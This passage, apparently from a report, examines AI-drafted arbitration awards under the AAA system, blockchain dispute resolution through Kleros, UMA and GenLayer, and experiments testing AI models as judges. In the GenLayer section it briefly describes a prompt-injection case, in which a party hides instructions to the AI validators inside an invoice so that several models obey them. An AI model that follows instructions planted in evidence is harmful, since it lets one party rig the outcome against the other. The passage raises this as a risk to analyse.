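Only the human arbitrator has access to both the draft and the whole file. The association trains him to review AI analyses, but at $500 an hour, $2,500 would pay for only five hours of work, even if the association kept none of it. Five hours may be enough for a dispute about one invoice, but not for hundreds of pages of drawings, emails and site records.

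He also depends on software that has had faults. Until the July update, it sometimes let arbitrators move on to the amounts before they had given the required feedback on the key issues. It could also use an unfinished analysis of an issue, and its assistant sometimes gave the same answer about different documents. The association fixed these problems and does not report that any of them affected an award.

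The case page could still wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, and the analysis of key issues sometimes failed to appear. The American Arbitration Association asks users who notice these problems to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. An arbitrator who relied on the case page without opening Marta's documents might not see that she had filed a statement, and she might never learn why her arguments were missing from the award.

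### What the loser can see and appeal

The parties receive the final award, but not the draft or the analysis of the key issues. The rules let Marta buy copies of documents stored on the platform, unless the association decides that they are privileged or confidential. She also agrees not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and agrees that neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything connected with the case. This adds to the immunity they already have. The clause doesn't mention QuantumBlack, but a negligence claim against it would face the same obstacles as one against any other developer.

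A good argument for keeping the draft secret is that disclosure would encourage the rubber-stamping it was supposed to expose. Suppose the draft awarded Marta $90,000 and the arbitrator, after reading the contract, awarded her nothing. If she could see the draft, she would treat it as proof that she should have won. Arbitrators who expected this would have a reason to leave drafts alone.

Arbitrators' deliberations are usually kept secret so that they can think freely and change their minds. That reason does not apply to the AI's draft itself, because it contains no arbitrator's thinking. But anyone who has both the draft and the final award can work out what the arbitrator changed, so a court can't release the draft without revealing a good deal about the arbitrator's thinking. Marta could run her documents through the simulator after losing, but the result would be weak evidence of what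 the draft contained, because the simulator works from only one side's submissions.

A private appeal would avoid the problem, since the appeal panel would compare the award with the record and would not need the draft. The AI rules provide no appeal, but they don't exclude the association's optional appellate rules, which would probably apply if Marta and the contractor had adopted them. A contractor that has just won has no reason to agree to an appeal, so she would need an appeal clause in place before the award. The $6,000 appeal filing fee is also more than twice what she paid for the arbitration.

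The parties can instead agree at the start that the award will be advisory. The loser can then refuse to accept it, and neither side can cite it in a later arbitration or lawsuit. This protects Marta from a bad award, but if she wins, she cannot make the contractor pay.

### Whether the award is the arbitrator's own

The American Arbitration Association says that "every award remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's." Andrew Barton, the vice-president in charge of the system, told Akin Gump that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award. The association's June 2026 statement, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, adds that no award is final until the arbitrator has reviewed the work, made any appropriate changes and signed.

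Elsewhere, the association has described the AI as having a larger role, and a losing party's lawyer would quote those descriptions. Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The original rules had the human arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it, and the association added "revising as needed" only in February 2026. The association's page *AI Arbitrator* calls the future of arbitration "AI-led and human-guided". McCormack said that arbitrators "supervise the work of the agents", meaning the AI programs that handle each stage. Diana Didia, the association's technology chief, said in its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that the system analyses the law and proposes outcomes that arbitrators must validate, unlike tools that only summarise documents and leave the arbitrator's judgment untouched.

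These quotations would not win the case, because Marta agreed to the AI's preliminary decision. The Quebec court cancelled an award because the arbitrator had departed from the procedure the parties had chosen, and the procedure Marta agreed to includes an AI draft. But the rules also require a human arbitrator to "hear and decide the case". If the arbitrator signed without reading anything, Marta could argue that he had broken this requirement and exceeded his powers.

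The contractor would reply that the rules let the arbitrator approve the draft and set no minimum amount of work. Marta's argument that nobody can approve a decision without considering it seems stronger. As with any AI draft, though, it would be hard to prove that the arbitrator never read the file.

The system meets several of Evans's conditions for awards that combine human and AI work. The arbitrator has relevant expertise, receives the evidence and can rewrite the whole draft. It is less clear whether he has enough time. The rules also do not give the criteria the system uses to choose among eligible arbitrators. If it favoured people who finish quickly, arbitrators who often rewrote drafts would get fewer cases. There is no evidence that it does, and the association could settle the question by publishing the criteria.

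The association's claim is therefore true only if the arbitrator considers the case and reaches his own conclusion, rather than just signing. Its other claim, that accountability "stays human", is harder to accept, because the arbitrator is immune from suit and cannot reopen a decision he later realises was wrong. He can lose future work if the association finds his reviews careless, but that would not help Marta.

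### Records that could distinguish review from a signature

The platform must already record some of the arbitrator's actions, since it is supposed to stop the arbitrator from setting amounts before giving feedback on the key issues. The association says auditability guides the design of its AI tools, but the rules give neither the parties nor a court a specific right to see these records.

Suppose the arbitrator approved the draft containing the misreading of Marta's clause without changing a word. If the log showed that he opened the draft at 10:02, signed it at 10:11 and never opened the contract, that would be strong evidence that he had delegated the decision. If it showed that he spent three hours on the case, opened the contract twice and asked the system to redo its analysis of the deadline before accepting the result, the misreading would be his own, and under *Oxford Health* an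 American court would let it stand. Good records would therefore protect many awards from challenge, including some wrong ones.

Any single measure can be misleading. A long session may include a lunch break, an arbitrator who prints the file leaves no record of reading it, and ten edits may change only punctuation. A short note of the arbitrator's provisional view on each key issue, saved before he sees the AI's analysis, would be better evidence. The platform already shows the analysis in a separate step, so it could ask for the note first. Some arbitrators would write perfunctory notes, but a note that addressed the thirty days would show that the arbitrator had thought about that point himself.

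A court would also need to know which software produced the draft. Didia said that systems need to be validated again whenever their underlying models change, and that many organisations don't know which models their tools run on. The association's rules fix on the day of filing which version of the rules governs a case, but they don't fix the software version. A case that began in June 2026 could have finished after the July update. An expert would need the software release, the model, the prompts and any error messages to find out whether a fault affected Marta's award. The platform should also save every analysis and draft, because a language model may respond differently if given the same request again.

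European law may eventually require some of this. Akin Gump lists log-keeping among the duties that the EU AI Act places on professional users of high-risk systems. Those duties start in December 2027 and would not help Marta, whose dispute has no connection with the EU. Even in Europe, the losing party does not gain a right to read the logs from the duty to keep them.

The association could give the parties useful information without releasing the AI's draft. It could attach a certificate to each award listing the software version, the time the arbitrator spent and the documents he opened, which would reveal little about his reasoning. The certificate should not state whether he changed the outcome, because if he had, the loser would learn that the AI had sided with her. The association could instead publish how often arbitrators change outcomes across all cases, once there are enough cases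 to conceal individual ones.

If the certificate showed that the arbitrator spent nine minutes on the case and never opened the contract, a judge could privately inspect the draft and edits. The main objection is that losing parties would use certificates to bring hopeless challenges, for instance because an arbitrator spent two hours on a case instead of four. Courts could discourage this by asking for the sealed records only when the certificate suggests that the arbitrator did not look at the evidence at all.

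## Blockchain arbitration and its appeals

A court may have to enforce an award from the American Arbitration Association's system. Blockchain arbitration is meant to remove that step. The parties lock the disputed money in a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that pays out when set conditions occur, and the program pays whoever wins a vote. Kleros and UMA use human voters, and GenLayer uses AI models. All three let someone contest a result without proving that the procedure was unfair, and rely on a larger group of voters to correct a smaller one.

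### How Kleros chooses and pays its jurors

Suppose Ana and her builder use Kleros's escrow service. Ana locks €20,000 in it before the work starts. Their contract specifies one of Kleros's specialised courts, the number of jurors and the possible rulings, such as refunding Ana or paying the builder. When the pipes leak, they send the dispute to the court and upload their evidence.

*Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes how people volunteer as jurors in the system by buying a crypto-token called PNK and staking it, or locking it up as a deposit, in a court that suits their skills. Software then draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes. Someone with 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens staked in a court has a 30 percent chance of getting each seat, and can get more than one. A limit of one seat per account would not prevent this, because a juror could spread the tokens over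 many accounts.

Each juror submits a scrambled vote and unscrambles it only after voting closes, so jurors cannot copy one another. The ruling with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for the ruling that finally prevails share the fees, along with part of the stakes of those who did not.

Suppose the fee is €30 per juror, each juror risks a €60 deposit, and two of Ana's three jurors vote for the builder. If nobody appeals, the third juror loses €60 and earns nothing, while the other two get €75 each. If Ana appeals and wins, those two lose their deposits and the third juror collects €210. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

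They also work out when it pays a juror to read the evidence. Let f be the fee, D the deposit, M the number of jurors, e the cost of the effort, and p the chance that a careful reading leads to the answer that finally wins. If the other jurors are careful, a careful juror can expect to earn:

(f + D) × (1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e

A juror who guesses saves the effort, e, but the first part of the formula is multiplied by t/p, where t is the chance that a guess matches the final ruling and p is the chance that a careful vote does. With three jurors, a €30 fee, effort worth €10, a p of 80 percent and a €20 deposit, a juror who tosses a coin still makes about €11 a case, while a careful one makes €20. If the deposit rises to €60, the coin-tosser loses €4 a case and the careful juror still makes €19.

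The deposit is less useful against a juror who asks a chatbot. By the same formula, a juror using a free chatbot that matches the final ruling 75 percent of the time would earn about €24 a case, more than the careful juror. This would be hard to detect, since Lesaege and colleagues admit that software has trouble telling a meaningful written justification from a random string. It does little harm if the chatbots are accurate and jurors use different ones. If many jurors use the same one, its mistakes could become the majority view, and the jurors who repeated them would keep their deposits.

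### What a larger jury adds

Ana can appeal just because she disagrees with the ruling. Each appeal goes to twice the previous number of jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. The appeal fee is the fee per juror times the new number of jurors, which comes to €210 for Ana's first appeal. That is a small fraction of the American Arbitration Association's appeal fee.

Lesaege and colleagues defend the growing juries partly as protection against bribery. If the builder could find Ana's jurors and had to pay each one €200 for a vote, buying two of three would cost €400. Winning three more rounds would take four of seven jurors, eight of 15 and 16 of 31, for a total of €6,000. Random selection also makes jurors hard to find. But if he found enough of them, he could still profit from a €20,000 dispute, so the jurors' anonymity matters more here than the number of appeals.

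Larger juries also make honest mistakes less likely to prevail, if jurors err independently. The table assumes two possible rulings and jurors who are each right 70 percent of the time. In the last column, jurors are still right 70 percent of the time on average, but in a fifth of cases they all make the same mistake.

| Jurors | Cost of the round at €30 each | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared mistake in 20% of cases |
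|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €90 | 78% | 77% |
| 7 | €210 | 87% | 79.5% |
| 15 | €450 | 95% | Just under 80% |
| 31 | €930 | 99% | Just under 80% |

If jurors' mistakes are independent, Ana's first appeal raises the chance of a correct ruling by nine percentage points. If jurors share a mistake in a fifth of cases, the appeal raises the chance by about three points, and no number of jurors can bring it above 80 percent. A bigger jury does worse on a question that misleads most people. If each juror has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a jury of three is right 35 percent of the time and a jury of seven 29 percent.

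Jurors are likely to share mistakes. They all see the same file, so a missing engineer's report misleads everyone, and they earn money by agreeing with the eventual majority. Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Kleros's designers expect jurors to converge on the truth in the same way, but jurors can also converge on a mistake. In Marta's contract, a quick reader might count the thirty days from the start of the extra work. A juror who reads the clause correctly but expects most others to misread it has a financial incentive to vote for the wrong answer.

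The designers reply that a later, larger jury will punish the quick readers. That works if the loser is likely to appeal and the next jury is likely to be more careful. Kleros's FAQ goes further, claiming that appeals always make the final decision converge to the truth. The table shows why that cannot be right if jurors share mistakes, and Lesaege and colleagues accept that jurors will sometimes be wrong.

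### Who pays for a Kleros appeal, and what the last jury decides

An appeal can also end without another vote. Usually, both sides must deposit money for the next round. If only one side raises the full amount, that side wins by default, even if it lost the previous round. Ana could win before three jurors, miss the deposit deadline while on holiday, and lose the €20,000.

To reduce this risk, Kleros lets strangers pay the deposit for either side. If their side wins, they get their money back and a share of the other side's extra deposit. Someone who thought the first jury was clearly right would have a reason to fund Ana's defence, but a dispute about a café's pipes may not attract investors' attention. Some contracts require only the person who appeals to pay, which removes the risk of losing by default, but they do not refund the fee even if the appeal succeeds.

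After enough rounds in one court, an appeal moves to a more general "parent" court. According to Kleros, the General Court is the last court an appeal can reach. The code for the second version of the system, on Code Climate, still lets each court set its fee per juror, the share of their stake that jurors can lose and the jury size at which appeals move to the parent court. Once a jury in the General Court exceeds a certain size, a further appeal leads to a vote on splitting Kleros into rival versions, as a last defence against someone who has bought a majority of the tokens.

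Under Kleros's policy, jurors in the General Court, its highest level of appeal, should uphold the lower ruling if they cannot reasonably be expected to have the skills to judge it, as in a plumbing dispute, and there is no evidence of an attack, such as bribery. The final appeal in a technical dispute can therefore resemble a state court's review of a request to set aside an arbitration award. Jurors check whether something corrupted the vote but do not reconsider the technical question.

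### A Mexican court enforces a Kleros decision

Kleros can only move money that the parties have locked up in advance. In the Mexican rental dispute that Lehmann discusses, the property and the rent were outside the blockchain, so the winner needed a court to enforce the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's post *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, the parties' clause required a human arbitrator to refer the dispute to Kleros and to "incorporate" its decision into his award. He sent the case on 3 November 2020 and received the jurors' decision on 23 November. He issued his award within days, and a court ordered its enforcement in May 2021.

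Virues, a Mexican lawyer and graduate of a Kleros fellowship, reports in *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* that the jurors had decided for the landlord. Virues writes that the court checked that neither the clause nor the proceedings conflicted with any statute, then ordered enforcement by public force.

It is unclear how closely the court looked at Kleros's role. The award mentions Kleros in its procedural history but not in the section containing the decision, which reads as though the arbitrator had decided alone. Abeer Sharma, who commented on the Wolters Kluwer post, cautioned that courts tend to enforce awards almost automatically. Virues's report ends with the court giving the tenant five days to comply, and Sharma assumed that the tenant did not resist. If so, nobody argued to the judge that the arbitrator had delegated his decision.

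A tenant who did object might still have lost. Unlike Jeanniot in Quebec, the Mexican arbitrator followed the procedure the parties had chosen, and he would arguably have taken a greater risk by ignoring the jurors. The tenant's better argument would be Lehmann's, that an award needs an arbitrator who judges the case. The clause left some doubt about whether this arbitrator was meant to do so because, as Wolters Kluwer points out, "incorporate" could mean that the jurors' decision bound him or that he should weigh it like an expert's opinion.

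The arrangement also makes the losing side depend on the arbitrator for protection. A court that receives an ordinary-looking award examines the arbitrator's procedure and may never ask whether the jurors saw the tenant's evidence. Only the arbitrator can check that, but he has little reason to do so if a clause requires him to copy the jurors' result.

### UMA and the bets on Polymarket

UMA votes determine much larger payments by settling contested bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy Yes or No shares in future events. Each share pays $1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. UMA is useful evidence because strangers apply written rules to facts, their decision binds people who disagree, and software pays the winners. However, these disputes are not arbitration in the legal sense, and the voters are not AI systems.

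When an event on Polymarket is over, someone proposes a result, which stands unless somebody challenges it. A challenger must stake $750, according to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*. After a second challenge, the question goes to holders of the UMA token, who have one vote per token. Voting takes two to four days, and betting can continue in the meantime. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winning side. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that a market had reached this last stage after two challenges.

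Polymarket says only 0.21 percent of its markets led to a UMA vote over twelve months. But *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's investigation, found 354 such votes in March 2026 alone, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Some votes concern very large markets. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026).

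### Voters with money on the result

Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket disputes from a recent four-month period and used public blockchain data to check whether the voters had bets on the outcome. In 36 disputes, at least one voter did, and these voters always chose the result that would pay them.

The Wall Street Journal published a similar analysis in May 2026, the original source of several figures that other outlets repeat. According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the newspaper linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. But it found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five, compared with Devor's 72 percent. That gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of 50. The two newspapers probably covered different periods or matched voters to bets differently.

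Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Voting for one's own bet also doesn't prove dishonesty, because a person who believes that an event happened will naturally bet on it and vote for it. But a court would accept neither defense from a human arbitrator who had secretly bet $50,000 on the claimant, even if the arbitrator sincerely believed in the claim. One voter whom UMA.rocks removed after allegations of market manipulation defended voting with a stake by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at risk do study the rules more closely, but they look for whatever helps their own side.

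A few holders also dominate the votes. The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. A Bloomberg analysis quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the tokens voted on Polymarket disputes. All of UMA's tokens together were worth only about $46 million in May 2026, so buying influence over a vote could cost little compared with what some markets pay out.

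Concentration also makes shared mistakes more likely. In March 2026, a $12 million market depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a March call. A voter with about 10 percent of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the odds of Yes rose to 96.5 percent without any new information. Polymarket then declared that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and No won. Because voters lose money by being in the minority, a thousand votes cast after such an announcement carry much less information than a thousand independent ones.

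### Strategy's bitcoin sale and who got a refund

In 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company with a large bitcoin reserve, would sell any of it by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in an official filing on 1 June. Blockport put the dispute at $150 million in its headline, while The Defiant reported a volume of more than $60 million.

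Betting was still open when the filing appeared. One trader read it and bet about $527,000 on Yes, while the market price implied that the sale had probably not happened. After bets like this one, Polymarket added a note to the market's page saying, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." On 3 June UMA voters chose No with 98.6 percent of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

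The traders read the question more naturally, since it asked about a sale and not an announcement. Two markets with the same question and later deadlines had already paid out on Yes without a dispute, so nobody seriously doubted that Strategy had sold. But those who bet on 1 June took a visible gamble, because the low price was a sign that other people read the rules differently. That argument is weaker against people who had bet on Yes in May, before the note existed.

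The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of which reading was right. The trader who lost about $500,000 argued that UMA voters must apply the rules as Polymarket writes them, so they had no choice once the note appeared. Polymarket cannot overrule a UMA vote, as The Defiant points out, but it can publish a reading of the rules before the vote. Likewise, an appeal panel's review would not be independent if the arbitrator could add a clause to the contract while the appeal was pending and the panel had to apply it.

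Whether losers got their money back has depended on the company. In March 2025, UMA voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States before April, although the two governments did not sign one until 30 April. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* puts that market at $7 million. A post on X, repeated in much of the press coverage, alleged that one holder had used three accounts to cast five million tokens, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds because it did not consider it a market failure. Yellow also describes a trader who lost a later bet on a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon and complained to token holders without success.

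According to Devor, Polymarket did refund traders in one case, and wrote on X that UMA "got this resolution wrong". This was probably the 2024 market on whether Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in creating a crypto-token. DL News reported that Polymarket objected to the ruling in that market. Polymarket explained at the time that its markets had to resolve to the truth. A bettor in the Ukraine market could fairly have asked for a refund too.

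### AI models as the jury

GenLayer is a blockchain whose smart contracts can use AI models to interpret ordinary language and web pages. Its developers describe it as a way to settle disputes in an economy of AI agents. If Ana and the builder used it, they would lock up the money as before, but no human juror would read the file.

According to GenLayer's documentation, one computer on the network acts as leader. Its AI model reads the contract and the evidence and proposes a result, for example that the builder should get the €20,000. Other computers, called validators, do the same task with their own models and submit encrypted votes. The leader then reveals its work and the validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result. For a limited time, anyone can appeal by posting a bond, which sends the dispute to a new and larger set of validators. There can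 be several rounds of appeal, and the last one is binding. Once the appeal period ends, the result is permanent.

Validators can agree even when their models reach different answers. Because models' outputs vary, whoever writes the contract can set criteria for when two results are close enough. Suppose the criteria accept anything within 25 percent of the leader's figure. If the leader proposes €20,000, a validator whose model arrived at €16,000 votes in favour. If that validator had been the leader, Ana would have paid €4,000 less, and the validator with the €20,000 result would also have voted in favour. The outcome of an appeal could then depend on which model happens to lead the next round.

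GenLayer explicitly relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, the mathematical result behind the rising percentages in the Kleros table, which requires independent errors. Suppose each AI model is right 90 percent of the time. If five models make independent mistakes, their majority is right in about 99 percent of cases. But if all the models make the same mistake in 8 percent of cases, the majority is right only about 92 percent of the time, so it is wrong about nine times as often as it would be with independent errors. Adding more models would not improve on the 92 percent.

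Using models from different companies helps, but they learned from much of the same text, and in Ana's case they would all read the same documents. If the builder hid instructions to the models in an invoice, several could obey them, and a larger panel on appeal would read the same invoice. A loser is also least likely to appeal a wrong result when it is unanimous, because the bond looks like wasted money. Ana might be better off appealing to three people than to thirty more models, even if each person was less accurate, as long as they made different mistakes.

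GenLayer could measure how often its validators make the same mistakes by giving them cases with known answers. If two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 1 percent of cases. If both are wrong in 8 percent, they share 80 percent of their errors, and appeals will correct very little. This test is a better measure of the appeal system than any single model's accuracy.

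GenLayer's network was still in testing in the latest reports. *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026), by Stakely, a company that runs validators, covered the start of a new test network in March. Another test network, Clarke, was to serve as a candidate for the main launch. In June Stakely (2026) reported that it had joined GenLayer's validators, which GenLayer was still adding to expand and test the system. GenLayer had listed as questions for the Bradbury stage which model suits each contract, how to penalise lazy or malicious validators, and how and when to appeal. Until it settles these, nobody can calculate what an appeal would cost Ana or how likely it would be to help.

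### What happens when the money moves first

If a smart contract pays the builder, he has no reason to ask a court to enforce the award. Ana's objections under Article V of the New York Convention don't help her, because they are defences to that request. To recover the money, she has to start her own case and pay for it.

She would first need to find a court with the power to hear her case. Blockchain arbitration has no seat unless the parties choose one in their contract, as Wolters Kluwer notes, and without a seat no court has the job of setting the decision aside. This leaves her worse off than foreign parties were in Belgium after 1985, when a loser with assets abroad could at least resist enforcement in the countries where those assets were held. If there were no seat, she could sue the builder for breach of contract and argue that the vote was not a binding award, or that she never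 validly agreed to it. He would reply that she had accepted the escrow and its rules. A court that agreed with her could order him to repay the money, but he might never do so if he had spent it or left the country.

Ana knows whom to sue, but Polymarket's bettors do not know who took the other side of their bets, and the UMA voters are anonymous. William Wood and Thomas Bush, who had bet that Strategy would sell, therefore sued the people behind the site in a New York state court on 3 July 2026. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), the defendants are the companies Adventure One QSS and Blockratize and the executives Shayne Coplan and Matthew Modabber, and none of the four is named as a UMA voter.

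The two traders allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want at least the $1 per share that a Yes result would have paid, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Their complaint focuses on the 1 June note, which is sensible because Polymarket wrote the note but could blame the vote on the token holders. The case would have been much harder if Polymarket had stayed silent and UMA had reached the same result on its own.

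Polymarket had legal reasons to leave disputes to UMA. Chepkova explains that adopting UMA in 2022 strengthened the company's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the jurisdiction of the American derivatives regulator. Nic Carter, an investor in crypto companies, told the Wall Street Journal that resolving disputes "should be Polymarket's responsibility". Polymarket's rival Kalshi decides disputes itself under rules filed with that regulator, and Devor reports that Polymarket's newer American platform does not use UMA either. A company that decides disputes itself may favour its own interests, but a losing customer knows who made the decision and where to find them.

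Responsibility could be even more scattered on GenLayer. Each validator's operator could say that it cast only one vote, the company that trained the model could say that it had never heard of Ana, and the contract's author could say that the network made the decision. Each defence is reasonable on its own. Ana would have to show that one participant's conduct caused her loss, but if eleven validators had voted nine to two against her, removing any one of them would not have changed the result.

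Automatic payment still has advantages. Many builders wait months for undisputed payments, and escrow guarantees that the money is there. Lesaege and colleagues give the example of a French entrepreneur who hires a programmer in Guatemala for a few hundred dollars. Neither would hire a lawyer over that sum, so a quick vote doesn't deprive them of a court review they would have used. Losing court review matters much more in a €20,000 dispute, where Ana could afford to go to court and would have a reason to.

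A contract could hold the money for three months after the last vote, the time the Model Law gives a party to challenge an award, and still keep most of these advantages. If money earns 5 percent a year, the delay would cost the builder about €250 on €20,000. During that time Ana could ask a court to order the builder not to collect. A judge can give that order to a builder with a known address, but not to a program that nobody controls. If the escrow holds digital dollars, the judge may also be able to order the company that issued them to freeze the payment.

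## Experiments and surveys on AI judges and their human reviewers

GenLayer's appeals will correct mistakes only if its AI models make different mistakes from one another. The American Arbitration Association's process protects Marta only if the human arbitrator notices when a draft is wrong. It is hard to judge either from awards, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### A war crimes appeal decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

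In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 U.S. federal judges had an hour to decide a war crimes appeal. They later repeated it with 91 law students. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal 100 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They posted their first results in January 2025.

The defendant had supported an army that killed civilians, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some participants received an earlier appeal ruling that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal. Separately, some read that the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and others read that he mocked the tribunal. Legally, only the earlier ruling should have mattered. The table gives the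 share of each group that upheld the conviction.

| Version of the case | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling supports the conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Earlier ruling points to reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Remorseful defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Defendant who mocked the tribunal | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The judges were much harsher toward the defendant who mocked the tribunal, and the earlier ruling did not influence them in the expected direction. GPT-4o and the students followed the ruling more often, and the defendant's character did not significantly affect their decisions. Three judges also gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

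Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly, but the table only partly supports this. When the earlier ruling pointed to reversal, the model still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. The earlier ruling was persuasive rather than binding, so these decisions were not necessarily errors, but they suggest that the model leaned towards confirming the lower court. That would be a serious flaw in an AI system that heard appeals.

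The judges' results are also uncertain, because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, only about eight to each. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to read in full, so it decided from summaries that it had written itself.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's remorse and then dismissed it. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it answered 17 or 18 to uphold in every version. This could matter in arbitration, where the parties can authorise an arbitrator to decide by fairness instead of strict law. GPT-4o would have been a poor choice for such a case.

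### A car accident and a perfect score

For their next experiment, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, chose a more ordinary question than a war crimes appeal, one that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had put to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly injured while her friend was driving. Her damages for pain and similar losses came to $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped them at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

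In some versions the case was in a Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others a South Dakota court had the case, and its rule pointed to whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took this to be the state where both friends had lived. The accident always happened outside that state, so the two tests gave opposite answers.

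GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. The older models did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92 percent, GPT-4o at 90 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini at 79 percent, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 75 percent, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout at 50 percent each. The test is now too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

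The judges' low score depends on what counts as an error. If each version of the case has equal weight, the judges followed the clear Wyoming rule about 77 percent of the time and the designers' reading of the South Dakota test about 45 percent. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota test has only one right answer, because it lets a court consider where the accident happened, where the injured person received treatment and other connections. A judge who chose the accident state may have weighed these connections differently without making a mistake. The Wyoming comparison is therefore fairer, and GPT-5 still did much better on it.

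Many of the judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31 percent applied it, although the designers considered it the correct answer for 46 percent. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so this reluctance is not unusual. Posner and Saran suggest that such departures might make the law fairer over time, in which case a machine that never departs from the rules would be a worse judge. This argument is weaker in arbitration, because a confidential award does not develop the law and two businesses that negotiated a contract usually expect the arbitrator to apply it. It is stronger for a consumer who could not negotiate the terms.

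Marta's dispute depended on a clause that gave her thirty days to ask for payment, which resembles the Wyoming rule more than the South Dakota test. GPT-5's score suggests that a current model would usually read such a clause correctly. But GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which was right in all the South Dakota runs and wrong in all the Wyoming runs. A hundred identical answers would have reassured anyone who did not know the rule.

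The 200 runs also show only how reliably one model answers one legal question, much as if the researchers had questioned one person 200 times rather than 200 judges. Another judge had already established the facts, so the model did not have to decide whom to believe or whether a document was genuine. An arbitrator in Ana's case would first have to work out why the pipes leaked, and neither experiment tested that skill.

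### When the order of the arguments changes the winner

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, argues that AI models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, partly because of doubts about their reliability. A model might correctly answer a standard version of a question, then change its answer when someone rephrases the question or reorders the arguments. The article also describes lawyers and judges who consider the models already "good enough" to help interpret contracts and statutes.

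Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no agreed right answer. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided who should win. The researchers then swapped the order of the parties in the trials that paired the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of these trials, depending on the model, and in 11 to 18 percent for the large commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1.

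Some of these changes were probably due to chance. Without any arguments, one set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of runs. Two runs of a model with that record would give different answers roughly 8 to 15 percent of the time, even if nothing changed. Swapping the parties changed its answer in 11 percent of trials, so there is little sign that the order influenced it. By contrast, one set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97 percent of runs without arguments but changed its answer in 18 percent of the swapped trials.

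It makes little difference to the losing party whether the order or chance decided the case. An institution could reduce both problems by running the case several times in each order and sending it to a person if the results differ. That would cost little, but it would not catch an error like GPT-4.1's, which appeared in every run.

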